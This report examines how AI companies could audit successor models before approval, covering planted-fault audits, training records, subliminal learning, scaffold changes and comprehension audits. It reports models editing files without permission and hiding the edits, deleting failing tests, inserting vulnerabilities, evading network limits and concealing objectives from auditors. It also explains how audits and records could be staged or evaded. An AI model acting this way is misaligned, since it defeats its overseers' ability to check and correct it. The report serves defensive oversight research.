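Experiments with planted faults give some idea of a gate's catch rate. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. According to *AuditBench* (2026), three found the hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it, as a customer would.

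Anthropic has since tried its auditing methods on other deliberately flawed models. The table combines the 2025 experiment with the later results Anthropic reports.

| Planted fault | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the scoring system and hiding it | Four human teams, three of them with weights and training data | Found by those three teams |
| Ten odd behaviours, produced by written instructions | Automated audit without people | 7 of 10 found |
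| Subtle misalignment in four models, from a realistic variant of training | Automated audit and a brief human review | 4 of 4 found |
| Attempts to undermine Anthropic by three models not trained to hide them | A person with an automated auditor | 3 of 3 found; 2 sound models cleared |
| Bugs inserted only after repeated use of one memory file | Anthropic's usual alignment audit | Missed |

The last result is the most worrying for a gate. The model began putting flaws into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same external memory file, and the audit never recreated those conditions. Anthropic notes that its staff did not use models this way at the time, so the fault would not have appeared, but a new tool could have triggered it without any change to the model. Anthropic's monitoring of real use did detect the harmful behaviour, and its tools for checking training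 data flagged the material used to create it.

The successes also have limits. In the third experiment, reviewers found concerning behaviour in all four comparison models too, though less of it, so at a gate they might have stopped those models as well. In the second experiment, the automated audit missed three behaviours. One was passive sabotage, where the model did worse research than it could, and the auditors could have mistaken this for ordinary incompetence.

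The samples are also very small. Finding three faults out of three is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 37%, because 0.37³ is about 5%. Clearing two sound models constrains the false-alarm rate even less. By the same reasoning, that rate could be as high as 78%.

Larger experiments with people are difficult because auditors who have learned the answer cannot search for the same fault again. *AuditBench* therefore provides a varied set of models with planted faults on which researchers can compare automated tools. The models are designed to resist direct questioning, since a fault that a model reveals when asked is too easy to find.

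A planted fault may still be a poor substitute for an accidental one in a more capable successor. The 2025 experiment is Anthropic's only major exercise in which researchers worked extensively to make the fault hard to find, and they used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model by today's standards.

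## What can reviewers learn from the way the successor was trained?

Anthropic's usual alignment audit missed the model that planted bugs only after repeated use of one memory file, but the company's data-checking tools flagged the training material behind the fault. In a process review, reviewers look for this kind of evidence in the code, data, rewards and decisions that produced a successor, whereas behavioural tests cover only what the finished model does. An older model may have done most of the work under human direction, so reviewers would be checking material that people largely did not write.

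### What reviewers would examine

Reviewers could start with the training code, confirming which snapshot the run started from, whether the code they were given is the code that ran, and what information reached the grader. If an error let the grader read the model's private reasoning as well as its answers, training would reward reasoning that the grader scored highly, and the successor's reasoning would look unusually clean in every test. Reviewers could find this error in the code, but if they relied on the tests, they would count its effects in the successor's favour. Anthropic reports a related incident that may have inadvertently influenced how Mythos Preview and other recent models use their written reasoning.

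Reviewers would trace where each training dataset came from, which model wrote or selected it, and what the filters removed. Some faults are much easier to find in the data than in the model's behaviour. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed that training can produce a model that appears aligned but writes insecure code when its instructions contain a trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2024. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as a precedent for sharp changes in behaviour that depend on a few words. A test without the trigger would miss this fault, but a search of the training data might find the trigger next to the insecure code.

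Reviewers also need to know what is missing from the training data. If the older model wrote a filter that discarded every example of an AI reporting another AI's misconduct, the remaining data would look ordinary. Reviewers would have to read the filter's rules and a sample of the discarded material. They should also search the training data for the audit tests. Anthropic keeps many details of its audit scenarios private so that future models do not learn them during training and recognise them later.

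In reinforcement learning, the grader and the practice environments largely determine what the model learns to do. Reviewers would look for ways to earn a high score through conduct the company doesn't want. During training, Mythos Preview tried to get around network limits to get data that would let it shortcut its task. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes, or about 100 in a million. A grader that checked only the final answers would reward all 100. A later test that always supplied enough data would give the model no reason to show the habit.

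The record of experiments and discarded options shows how many attempts came before the successor. Suppose a company trains 20 unacceptable variants, each with an independent 5% chance of passing the safety tests by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. That variant's test results would look the same as those of a model that passed on the first attempt, so reviewers need the record to know how much to trust them. If the record shows many discarded variants, reviewers can ask for new tests that weren't used to choose the model. The record would also show whether the successor descends from a rejected model, as OpenAI's future GPT-6 models may descend from GPT-6.1 Astra.

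Reviewers also need to check the evaluation code, because an error there can turn misconduct into a good score. They would check how it treats crashes, which sessions it leaves out and what instructions it gives the judge. If the code counted every timeout as a pass, a successor that misbehaved mainly in very long sessions would look safer than it is. Such errors are an ordinary part of research, and *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) describes one found in the scoring of its own coding experiment. Reviewers can test the code by feeding it transcripts that contain known misconduct and checking that it reports failures.

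### Are training records harder to stage than behaviour?

A successor that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends, but it cannot change the data it learned from. If the company locks its records during training, they give reviewers evidence that does not depend on whether the finished successor knows it is being tested.

This argument is good if reviewers distrust only the successor. It is weaker if the older model wrote the records, because that model could have staged them. The model in training can also interfere with records of its own episodes if it has access to them.

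Records may also be incomplete because of the model's own actions. One early version of Mythos Preview found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then made sure the edits would not appear in the change history, which reviewers normally use to see who changed what. Other early versions, asked to find vulnerabilities in software, occasionally inserted some and presented them as if they had already been there, though Anthropic saw this only inside an isolated sandbox. During training, the model also sometimes deleted failing tests instead of fixing the underlying problem, so a reviewer who saw only the remaining tests would see them all pass.

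In other ways, AI-run research is easier to audit than human research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems produce extensive logs, written reasoning and activations. A human researcher's reasons for dropping an experiment may exist only in her memory. But the company has to capture the AI systems' traces with a separate system that the agents cannot edit. For instance, it could log every file change at the storage level, compare this log with the change history, and seek an explanation for any edit that appears in only one.

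Reviewers can also repeat parts of the process. For example, they could run the recorded filter on the recorded raw data to see whether it produces the dataset the company says it used. Repeating a whole frontier training run would usually be far too expensive, but rerunning filters and scoring code costs much less.

Even with complete records, reviewers can miss a problem by examining one change at a time. Bodkin and colleagues cite work by Casserini and colleagues on "agentic entropy", a gradual drift in AI-written software that comparing successive versions does not reveal. A hundred small changes to a reward function could each look reasonable but together reward something nobody wanted. Reviewers should also compare the whole training process with the one they last approved.

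Many outside evaluators could not currently do this work. Bodkin and colleagues note that a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum covers access to AI systems, data and documentation, but doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people involved. METR's staff inside Anthropic are better placed, since they have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors.

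### When a correct process produces an unwanted model

Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) argue in *When code isn't law* that nobody can directly audit a deep-learning system against regulations, because its behaviour emerges from training instead of intentional design. Reviewers could confirm that every line of the training code works as intended and still approve a misaligned model, because the code specifies how to adjust the weights but not what the successor will do in a particular situation.

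Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it misaligned much more generally. In later work, they trained models on outdated bird names from a nineteenth-century book, and the models sometimes behaved as if it were the nineteenth century. Neither change depended on a bug in the training program. A reviewer would have had good reason to object to the insecure code, but the bird names would probably have seemed harmless.

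Subliminal learning is harder still to spot, because the data contain no visible sign of the trait. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers, meaning they trained an existing model further on a small dataset. The student never saw the instruction, but sometimes acquired the same preference.

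Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with small open models. For each dataset, they collected 10,000 outputs, keeping only those made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators. A Qwen model with seven billion weights mentioned cats in 9.5% of its answers about preferences before this training and in up to 39% afterwards. For owls, the figure rose from 1.3% to as much as 21.4%.

The effect depended on a cheap training method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each original weight matrix *W*₀ unchanged and learns a small addition:

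*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*.

*B* has *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows, and α controls the size of the change to the weights. The rank *r* limits how complex that change can be. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

At rank 2, the student mentioned cats in 10.7% of answers, little more than before. The figure peaked at rank 8 and fell to 1.2% at rank 256. The peak rank varied between animals, and some preferences, such as one for dolphins, did not transfer. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. They suspect that at some ranks the student matches the teacher's numbers by taking on the preference entangled with them instead of just learning the number patterns.

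The system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, also mattered. One prompt identified the student as Qwen and another as ChatGPT. The table shows how often Qwen students trained at rank 8 with a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

| Prompt during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
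| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |
| Empty | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |

The second row should worry reviewers most, because if they tested that student only under the Qwen prompt, they would conclude that it almost never mentioned wolves. Wolves were an extreme case, since the same ChatGPT prompt produced no preference for owls. Reviewers should still test a successor with the prompts it saw in training and the ones staff will use.

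The researchers could often trace the trait to particular words. They recovered most of the effect by switching on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and little of it by switching the addition on everywhere else. With an empty prompt, the trait was instead tied to the markers that separate turns, which are present in every chat.

These results suggest that accidental transmission is fragile, and a company that trains all of a successor's weights may largely avoid it. But they do not rule out accidental transmission in frontier models. Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent effects in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. The preferences Nief and colleagues studied, for animals, trees and bands, were harmless and may spread differently from a disposition to deceive. Someone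 who wanted to transmit a trait could probably do so more reliably, since Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) achieved more consistent transfer with a steering pattern trained for the purpose.

A frontier company could not easily avoid the channel altogether, because the training data for Mythos Preview already included material generated by other models. Schrodi and colleagues offer a possible filter. They found that the trait passes to the student through the places in the data where teacher and student would predict different text, and that ignoring those places during training stops the transfer. But the student presumably also has the most to learn from its teacher in those places, so a company that ignored them all could lose much of the data's value.

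Keeping a record of which model wrote each dataset seems more practical. If the company later found a fault in the older model, it could use the record to identify which successors to retest or retrain, though reviewers could not tell from the record whether a trait had passed on. Testing one batch of data would be a poor substitute. Nief and colleagues found that how strongly a trait passed from teacher to student varied mostly with the particular dataset the teacher produced, and much less with the random choices made in training the student.

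### Screening training transcripts

Anthropic says reinforcement learning transcripts are its most abundant early evidence about a new model. For Mythos Preview, it sampled several hundred thousand from across much of training. Tools running on Claude Opus 4.6 summarised each transcript and rated how surprising or concerning the behaviour was. Several researchers then read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

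This screening found the attempts to get around network restrictions. It also flagged a broader tendency, seen in about 0.2% of episodes, for the model to gain more access to its environment after meeting an obstacle. The model sometimes opened a command line from a restricted graphical interface or recovered information that was deliberately hidden as part of the task. It sometimes did such things even when instructed not to. Anthropic found no clear deception unrelated to the task and no sign of unexpected coherent goals.

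Some of these findings matched behaviour elsewhere. Mythos Preview used the same network technique in the behavioural audit, when an investigator model explicitly asked it to escape a sandbox. Training transcripts can therefore show reviewers what to test for, but they are less useful for predicting how often a behaviour will occur in real work, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview.

A sample of this size can also miss rare events. If a fault occurred in one episode in a million, a random sample of 300,000 would have about a 26% chance of including it, and the screening tool would still have to detect it. Reviewers can improve their chances by adding episodes with unusually high scores, since training reinforces those, and by searching for specific actions, such as edits to a grader.

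The summaries are also a problem because the company was using one model to screen its successor's training. Even the full transcripts could leave out some of Mythos Preview's reasoning, since it sometimes seemed to think about its grader during training without writing this down.

### Counting the faults that review missed

Companies rarely know how good their own process review is. Chan and colleagues propose measuring this through "oversight effectiveness retrospectives". A company would randomly sample AI-produced work, including code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how training runs were monitored. For each item, it would record what kind of human review the item received, how much AI assisted the reviewer, and what defects anyone found during the review or later. It would then report the share of items with defects and how long the defects took to surface, grouped by severity.

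Suppose reviewers find 40 defects in a sample of code changes before the company uses them, and staff find another 20 over the next six months. The reviewers caught 40 of the 60 known defects, or 67%. This is an upper limit on their catch rate for that sample, because any undiscovered defects would lower it.

The delay is a serious problem for a gate because the company may have trained a successor with the faulty code by the time the last 20 defects appear. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws that reach a trained model are costly to fix and may not be detectable. They also describe the retrospectives as lagging indicators with no clear point at which work should stop. The figures are still useful for deciding how much to trust the next review.

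The retrospectives would be difficult to run, and Chan and colleagues expect them to take more effort than their other measures of oversight. People can usually agree on what counts as a bug, but not always on whether an analysis is defective. Much of the work mixes human and AI contributions, so the company would have to label who wrote what. Its existing checks may also be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones. And if managers send the riskiest changes for the most thorough review, those changes could have more defects than lightly reviewed ones, which would make thorough review look worse than it is.

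Another of their proposals, oversight red-teaming, could give a company an earlier answer. The company would instruct a model to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws in a closed copy of its research environment, then measure what share of the attempts its usual checks detected. It would learn this catch rate before a real failure, but only for sabotage somebody thought to request. Recording each real attempt to subvert research, and how staff discovered it, would fill some of the gap.

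Chan and colleagues also suggest asking staff how AI contributed to major decisions, such as launching a training run. These questions could be part of the sign-off. The answers would help reviewers tell whether AI supplied an analysis or people adopted its recommendation almost unchanged. Staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations, so reviewers should compare the answers with the logs.

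### Changes outside the model

All of this assumes that the company trains a new model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that a system can improve without any change to its weights, through changes to its scaffold. The scaffold is the software around a model, including its tools, tests, instructions and way of dividing up tasks. In their example, an agent writes a script for running tests in isolation and keeps it for later rounds, which lets it check changes to its code that it could not check before.

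Their reasoning starts from a quality score between 0 and 1. Let *V*₀ be the starting score, *B* the highest score the agent can reach with its present scaffold, and η₁, η₂ and so on the gains from successive rounds of revision. The gains cannot add up to more than the room available:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ *B* − *V*₀.

Because the agent's performance has a ceiling, the gains from repeated revision must shrink towards zero. If the agent starts at 0.4 and its ceiling is 0.6, revision can add at most 0.2. If a new tool raises the ceiling to 0.8, the possible gain doubles to 0.4, although the weights are the same. The model still limits what the system can achieve, but that limit may be well above the system's performance when reviewers approved it.

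The mathematics is simple and sound, but it relies on the assumption that a rewritten scaffold can raise the ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call this a hypothesis and have not tested it. In their coding experiment, each extra round of revision helped less, as a fixed ceiling would predict. They saw a similar decline in the amount of code changed across 401 real development sessions, but 9,395 sessions from before AI tools showed the same pattern, so the cause could be something else. They propose holding a model fixed, adding capabilities to its scaffold one at a time, and measuring how many more tasks it can solve.

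According to their analysis, adding more agents and choosing the best of their answers gets the system to the best agent's ceiling sooner but does not raise it. A majority vote can do better only if the agents fail on different tasks. In their test, 30 agents from one model family tended to fail on the same tasks, and a majority failed on 23 of 55.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues observe that current safety frameworks test models with good scaffolding but schedule new assessments around training. A gate triggered by new weights would have the same gap. Staff could get a successor approved with one set of tools, then let it rewrite them, and no rule would require another review. The rewritten tools could change its behaviour as well as its abilities. Anthropic's memory-file experiment showed how a new tool might activate a fault already in the model.

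If agents change the scaffold every day, reviewing every edit would be impractical. A company could instead require another review when a successor receives a new permission or a new kind of tool, such as lasting memory. Chan and colleagues propose listing the actions AI systems may take with and without human approval, which would make permission changes easier to notice. The company could also rerun a fixed set of research tasks each month with the same weights and the current scaffold. If the successor solved 40 of 100 tasks when it was approved and now solves 60, reviewers should examine it again and repeat the behavioural tests with the new tools.

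Such a trigger would raise some false alarms, because a better scaffold may bring only a small, harmless improvement. But the trigger may become more important with each generation. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite work by Xue and Yang (2026), who let models design their own improvement process. A strong model outperformed human-designed pipelines, while a medium one did worse. If that pattern holds, a more capable successor will gain more from rewriting its tools, and an approval based on its original scaffold will go out of date sooner.

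## How can one check that the people who approve understand?

A manager can approve a successor model that passed all its tests without knowing what went into it. Bodkin and colleagues consider such approval meaningless, and in October 2026 they proposed the comprehension audit to detect it. If the people responsible for a piece of AI research could not explain it in an oral examination, the company would have to stop relying on the research until they could.

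Nobody has tried this yet. The grading rules are immature, and the proposal's two worked examples are fictional cases that Claude drafted.

### How a comprehension audit would work

Auditors would examine a "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe, an added dataset or a finished experiment. It may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, regardless of how much AI did.

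The auditors would spend months inside the company, with access to its code, documents and plans, and would need to be about as technically skilled as the staff. They would choose some contributions at random and others because the work is important or new, or because there are signs that nobody looked at it closely, such as a team producing more code while its reviewers comment less. They would prepare without telling the team, by reading the code, the results and the records of decisions. At this stage they could drop a contribution that looked low-risk or well understood, unless it had been chosen at random.

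The team would hear of the audit only then. The proposal doesn't set a notice period, but the notice should be too short for anyone to catch up on work they never understood. The team's organisation would choose who attends, and the auditors could summon others who had a real part in the work. If the meeting didn't happen in time, the contribution would go on hold.

The meeting would last up to about ninety minutes and resemble a thesis defence. Staff could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to produce answers. They would have to say when an answer rested on something they learned after finishing the work.

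Follow-up questions are an important part of checking understanding. In one fictional example, a team has built a program that trains many versions of a model, ranks them and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, somebody reviewed every change, and the automatic checks all passed. The team lead explains the design fluently and says that the program leaves out runs that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague finds that it fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody in the room knows whether that has happened, and the team fails.

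How much the staff must know depends on the subject. They need a deep understanding of the design, how the code behaves and the process they followed, and good familiarity with the key findings and the analysis of results. They need only a limited understanding of the model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour, and nobody has to know more about these than researchers in the field do. No single person has to know everything, but for each important aspect, at least one of the people responsible must be able to answer questions about it.

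The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important areas, or gaps caused by a colleague's departure, and sets a deadline for closing them. One critical gap means failure. The auditors grade understanding rather than the quality of the research. In the second fictional example, an engineer gets an odd benchmark result, repeats the run and reports only the second one. The engineer cannot justify leaving out the first run but knows exactly what was done and what remains unresolved, so the team passes, with recommendations. Reviewers at a gate would therefore still have to judge separately whether the work is good.

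After a failure, the company would have to pause development of the contribution and the release, including internal use, of every system that depends on it. If the team that changed a successor's training recipe failed, staff could not start using the successor until the team had closed the gap in its understanding and the auditors had checked this. Sometimes the team might only need to study the code and find it sound. An executive would be responsible for the remedy and have a deadline. After repeated failures, or a single failure in a critical system, the unit would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases and add safeguards.

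The team or its managers could appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight group. The hold would stay in place during the appeal. The board would rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team could study before a second examination.

### How many audits it would take

Auditors can examine only a sample of the work. The table shows how many random audits they would need for a given chance of finding at least one failure. The formula is the same as the one for rare misconduct in behavioural tests.

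| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the chance is 58%. These figures assume that auditors recognise every lack of understanding. If they missed half, they would measure a true failure rate of 25% as 12.5%, and would need 35 audits instead of 17 for a 99% chance of finding a failure.

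Even if 17 audits in a row pass, the failure rate could still be as high as about 16%, at 95% confidence. Random audits can detect a general loss of understanding in a company, but they are a poor way to decide whether to approve a particular successor. If 200 contributions went into the successor and one contained a serious fault that nobody understood, 17 random audits would have an 8.5% chance of including that contribution. Reviewers at a gate would do better to require audits of the few contributions that most influence the successor's behaviour, such as its reward functions and data filters.

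Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of at least 22 audits over about three months. They estimate that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting onboarding and arranging access. That comes to about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit, which a frontier company could easily manage. Failures in the pilot would not halt anything. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately, and the pilot would count their grading as consistent enough if they agreed at least 90% of the time.

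But if the pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the auditors were easy to satisfy. A company could test the auditors by asking a few people to present work they had never read, much as researchers test behavioural audits on models with planted faults.

### Does relying on AI weaken understanding?

Audits are worth doing only if people who hand work to AI lose track of it, and some say they have. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite Kosmyna and colleagues, who found in 2025 that people who wrote essays with a language model recalled less.

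The most relevant experiment is in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin randomly divided 52 developers into two groups of 26 and had them learn Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. All used Python regularly, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks. One group could use a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Both groups then took a quiz on the same concepts without AI.

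The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15% of the available points, though the paper reports a gap of 17%. The two averages were about three-quarters of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's *d* = 0.738, *p* = 0.010). If the scores were normally distributed, the average developer without AI did better than 77% of those with it. The gap was largest on debugging, the skill a person most needs to find errors in AI-written code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39).

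Within the AI group, the results varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
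| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the table cannot show that asking questions caused the higher scores. The groups in the first and last rows both handed in code that the assistant had written, but one group understood it far better. An auditor who read only the code would have had trouble telling them apart.

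Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping their comparison group from using AI. In two early pilots, 35% and then about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it, even though the second pilot had stricter instructions. The researchers changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. An audit held over a video call would need similar precautions.

It is unclear how far the result applies to AI companies. Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the work, notes that the quiz came straight after the task and may not predict long-term skill. The developers were also learning something new, and a researcher who supervises familiar work may lose less. But Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents, which require less thought from the user than a chat assistant does. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions the common reading of the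 paper as proof that AI makes people slower and dumber, and the main experiment does not show that it makes them slower.

In a preregistered experiment on writing cover letters, however, people who practised with an AI tool improved more on a test the next day than people who practised alone, although they put in less effort. People who only saw a letter written by AI improved about as much, so the benefit probably came from seeing good examples. This is encouraging for training new staff but less relevant to reviewers, who have to notice what is wrong with plausible work.

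*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a change in practice style between cohorts in field data. The change is consistent with greater use of AI, but the study could not establish that AI caused it. The evidence supports checking whether staff understand their work, but a company cannot use it to estimate how many do not.

### How much understanding is enough?

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that human oversight is empty below a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A person above it can, without help from AI, find unsupported steps and contradictions in a fluent answer, reconstruct the reasoning behind a piece of work under time pressure, and recognise when the evidence is too thin to go ahead. Being good at one of these does not make up for being unable to do another.

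At a sign-off gate, a reviewer who understands enough might notice that the test results do not support the safety claim, work out from the training records what could have gone wrong, and know that this is a reason to refuse. The reviewer does not need to be able to do all the work by hand. Similarly, a software developer may forget a language's exact syntax but has to know what assumptions the program makes and how it could fail. One way to test the developer's understanding is to insert a bug and ask them to diagnose it unaided.

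Lin and colleagues distinguish this from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer may distrust every AI-written report and still be unable to find what is wrong with it. Warnings would do little to help that reviewer, who needs practice and time.

They also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly. During routine work, AI makes up for what people no longer know, so the loss becomes visible only when something unusual happens. This is plausible, but their paper argues for it without an experiment and gives no numerical threshold. If oversight does collapse below a certain level of understanding, a company should keep its reviewers well above that level. If it instead weakens gradually as understanding fades, any pass mark is partly arbitrary, and the trend from one quarter to the next would be more informative.

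One person may not be able to understand a whole successor model well enough to meet the threshold. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that someone approving an agent's work has to judge each decision as an expert would, foresee unintended effects, follow a plan through many steps and keep track of what the agent has already done. They argue that current interfaces do not support this much mental work.

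Bodkin and colleagues get around the problem by letting a team pool its knowledge, but pooled knowledge can also have gaps. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) defines collective understanding more strictly, requiring that people can find and combine each other's expertise and examine disagreements. Suppose one engineer understands a data filter and another understands the reward function, but neither has noticed that the filter removes the examples that would have kept the reward from encouraging deceit. Each could answer every question about their own part, so auditors would have to ask how the parts affect each other, which the proposed grading rules allow for.

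### Examining the person who signs

Comprehension audits test the people who did the research, but executives usually make the final decision at the main AI companies. A chief executive could approve a successor model without understanding the case for approving it, even if the hundreds of engineers who built it were well informed.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate check on the decision-maker, who would write a Personal Understanding Statement claiming, with evidence, that they understand enough to make the decision. The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself and the reasons for framing the decision that way. The decision-maker would have to show that they can explain each of these, reason about it, make predictions from it,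 challenge it and revise their view of it. An examiner might ask an executive what would happen if monitoring of the successor failed for a day, and what finding would make them withdraw their approval.

The decision-maker must also list in the statement what they do not understand and say whether it matters. This may be the statement's most useful part, because an executive who has to write down that nobody can explain a sudden drop in reported misconduct has a reason to wait and will find it harder to claim ignorance later.

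Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wants a frontier coding agent to write its product code. They devised tests for all four subjects but have not yet tried them on a decision-maker. No executive could master every detail of a successor model, so executives must rely on staff to some extent. The statement and the audit would complement each other, because an executive has better grounds for relying on engineers who have passed an independent examination.

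### Objections to comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues ask for no more knowledge of a model's internals than the field has, so approvers could pass even though researchers cannot fully explain how neural networks work. Their deeper requirements concern code, design and process, which people wrote or directed and ought to be able to explain.

This answer makes the audit feasible, but it leaves out the most important thing to establish at a gate, which is how the successor is disposed to behave. The researchers who trained models on outdated bird names could have passed such an audit without foreseeing the result. A company would therefore need behavioural tests even if its staff passed every audit.

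Staff could also cram for the audit. The short notice and unplanned follow-up questions are meant to make this difficult, and auditors look for evidence that the team understood the work when it accepted it. Design notes from the time would help, but AI can write those too, so live answers should probably count for more. Cramming does less harm for the contribution under audit, because a team that really learns its code in two days now understands that code. But its pass would make the company's unaudited work look better understood than it is.

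The prospect of an audit might itself make approvers more careful. Mosier and colleagues found in 1996 that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues expect a similar effect on research staff but have no data on it.

A more serious worry is that companies could capture their auditors. There are only a few frontier companies, and an auditor who depends on one of them for fees or access has a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues propose rotating auditors and having the review board supervise them. They think the best protection would be mandatory audits by firms the company does not choose. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic have much of the access they would need to test what staff understand, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has committed to such testing.

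Rules about independence would not create more qualified auditors. Auditors have to be about as expert as the researchers they question, and the companies compete for the same people. Auditors may also use AI to prepare. If experts everywhere came to depend on AI to read code, auditors would also lose the ability to read it without AI.

The last objection is that the person who approves could take the blame for a system they could not understand or control. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such cases. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's version, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. An engineer who accepted 500 AI-written changes because a deadline left no time to read them could end up in that position.

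Bodkin and colleagues would forbid disciplinary action and keep audit results out of performance reviews. They would hold the whole team responsible and require an executive to put things right after a failure. They add that engineers, unlike the people Elish described, are supposed to control their own contributions. Automation puts that control in doubt, because engineers may direct the work in name only while agents produce it faster than anyone can follow. Even if audit results stay out of performance reviews, colleagues will also know whose audit delayed a release.

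Lin and colleagues offer a better principle, which is that people should be accountable only to the extent that they can check and intervene. When someone cannot, the organisation has to redesign the work, narrow that person's role or give the responsibility to someone who can. On that principle, if managers set a pace that leaves engineers no time to read what their agents write, a failed audit is a reason to slow the agents down. Sending the engineers to study would get one contribution through, but they would be just as far behind on the next.

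## When does approval under time pressure become a rubber stamp?

A reviewer may have one day to decide on a successor that would take her a month to understand. Her approval is a rubber stamp if nothing she could have found in that time would have changed the decision. A high approval rate doesn't prove this, because most successors may be acceptable. A short review doesn't prove it either, because even Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview could have caught a blatant fault.

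### How a careful gate decays

The simplest cause of rubber-stamping is volume. Suppose a team has time to examine 100 snapshots a year properly and approves the rest without examining them. Suppose also that one snapshot in ten is unacceptable, and that when the team examines snapshots, it flags 60% of the unacceptable ones and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable ones. The table shows the average result as the company submits more snapshots.

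| Snapshots submitted | Refused | Approval rate | Unacceptable snapshots approved | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.5 | 89.5% | 4 | 60% |
| 200 | 10.5 | 94.8% | 14 | 30% |
| 400 | 10.5 | 97.4% | 34 | 15% |

The team works equally hard in every row and refuses 10 or 11 snapshots a year, but the catch rate falls by three quarters. A manager who saw only the rising approval rate might conclude that the models were improving. An unread snapshot gets the same signature as one examined for a week.

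A fixed launch date can turn approval into a rubber stamp even for a single successor. If training ends two weeks late and the launch date doesn't move, reviewers have two weeks less. They will probably drop the slowest work first, such as tests that run for days or a close reading of the training data, although this work is the most likely to find what quick tests miss.

A long run of harmless cases then makes the shortcuts look sensible. If one successor in 100 is unacceptable, a reviewer has a 37% chance of seeing 100 in a row without an unacceptable one. After finding nothing, she starts to feel that checking is wasted effort. She would feel the same if some had been faulty but the faults had not yet been discovered.

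The reviewer also pays for a refusal straight away, in arguments with colleagues and a delay that everyone can trace to her. Call that cost *K*. A wrong approval costs her *L*, but only if the successor really is unacceptable (probability *b*) and somebody later traces the harm to her decision (probability *t*). If she thinks only of her own position, she refuses when

*btL* > *K*.

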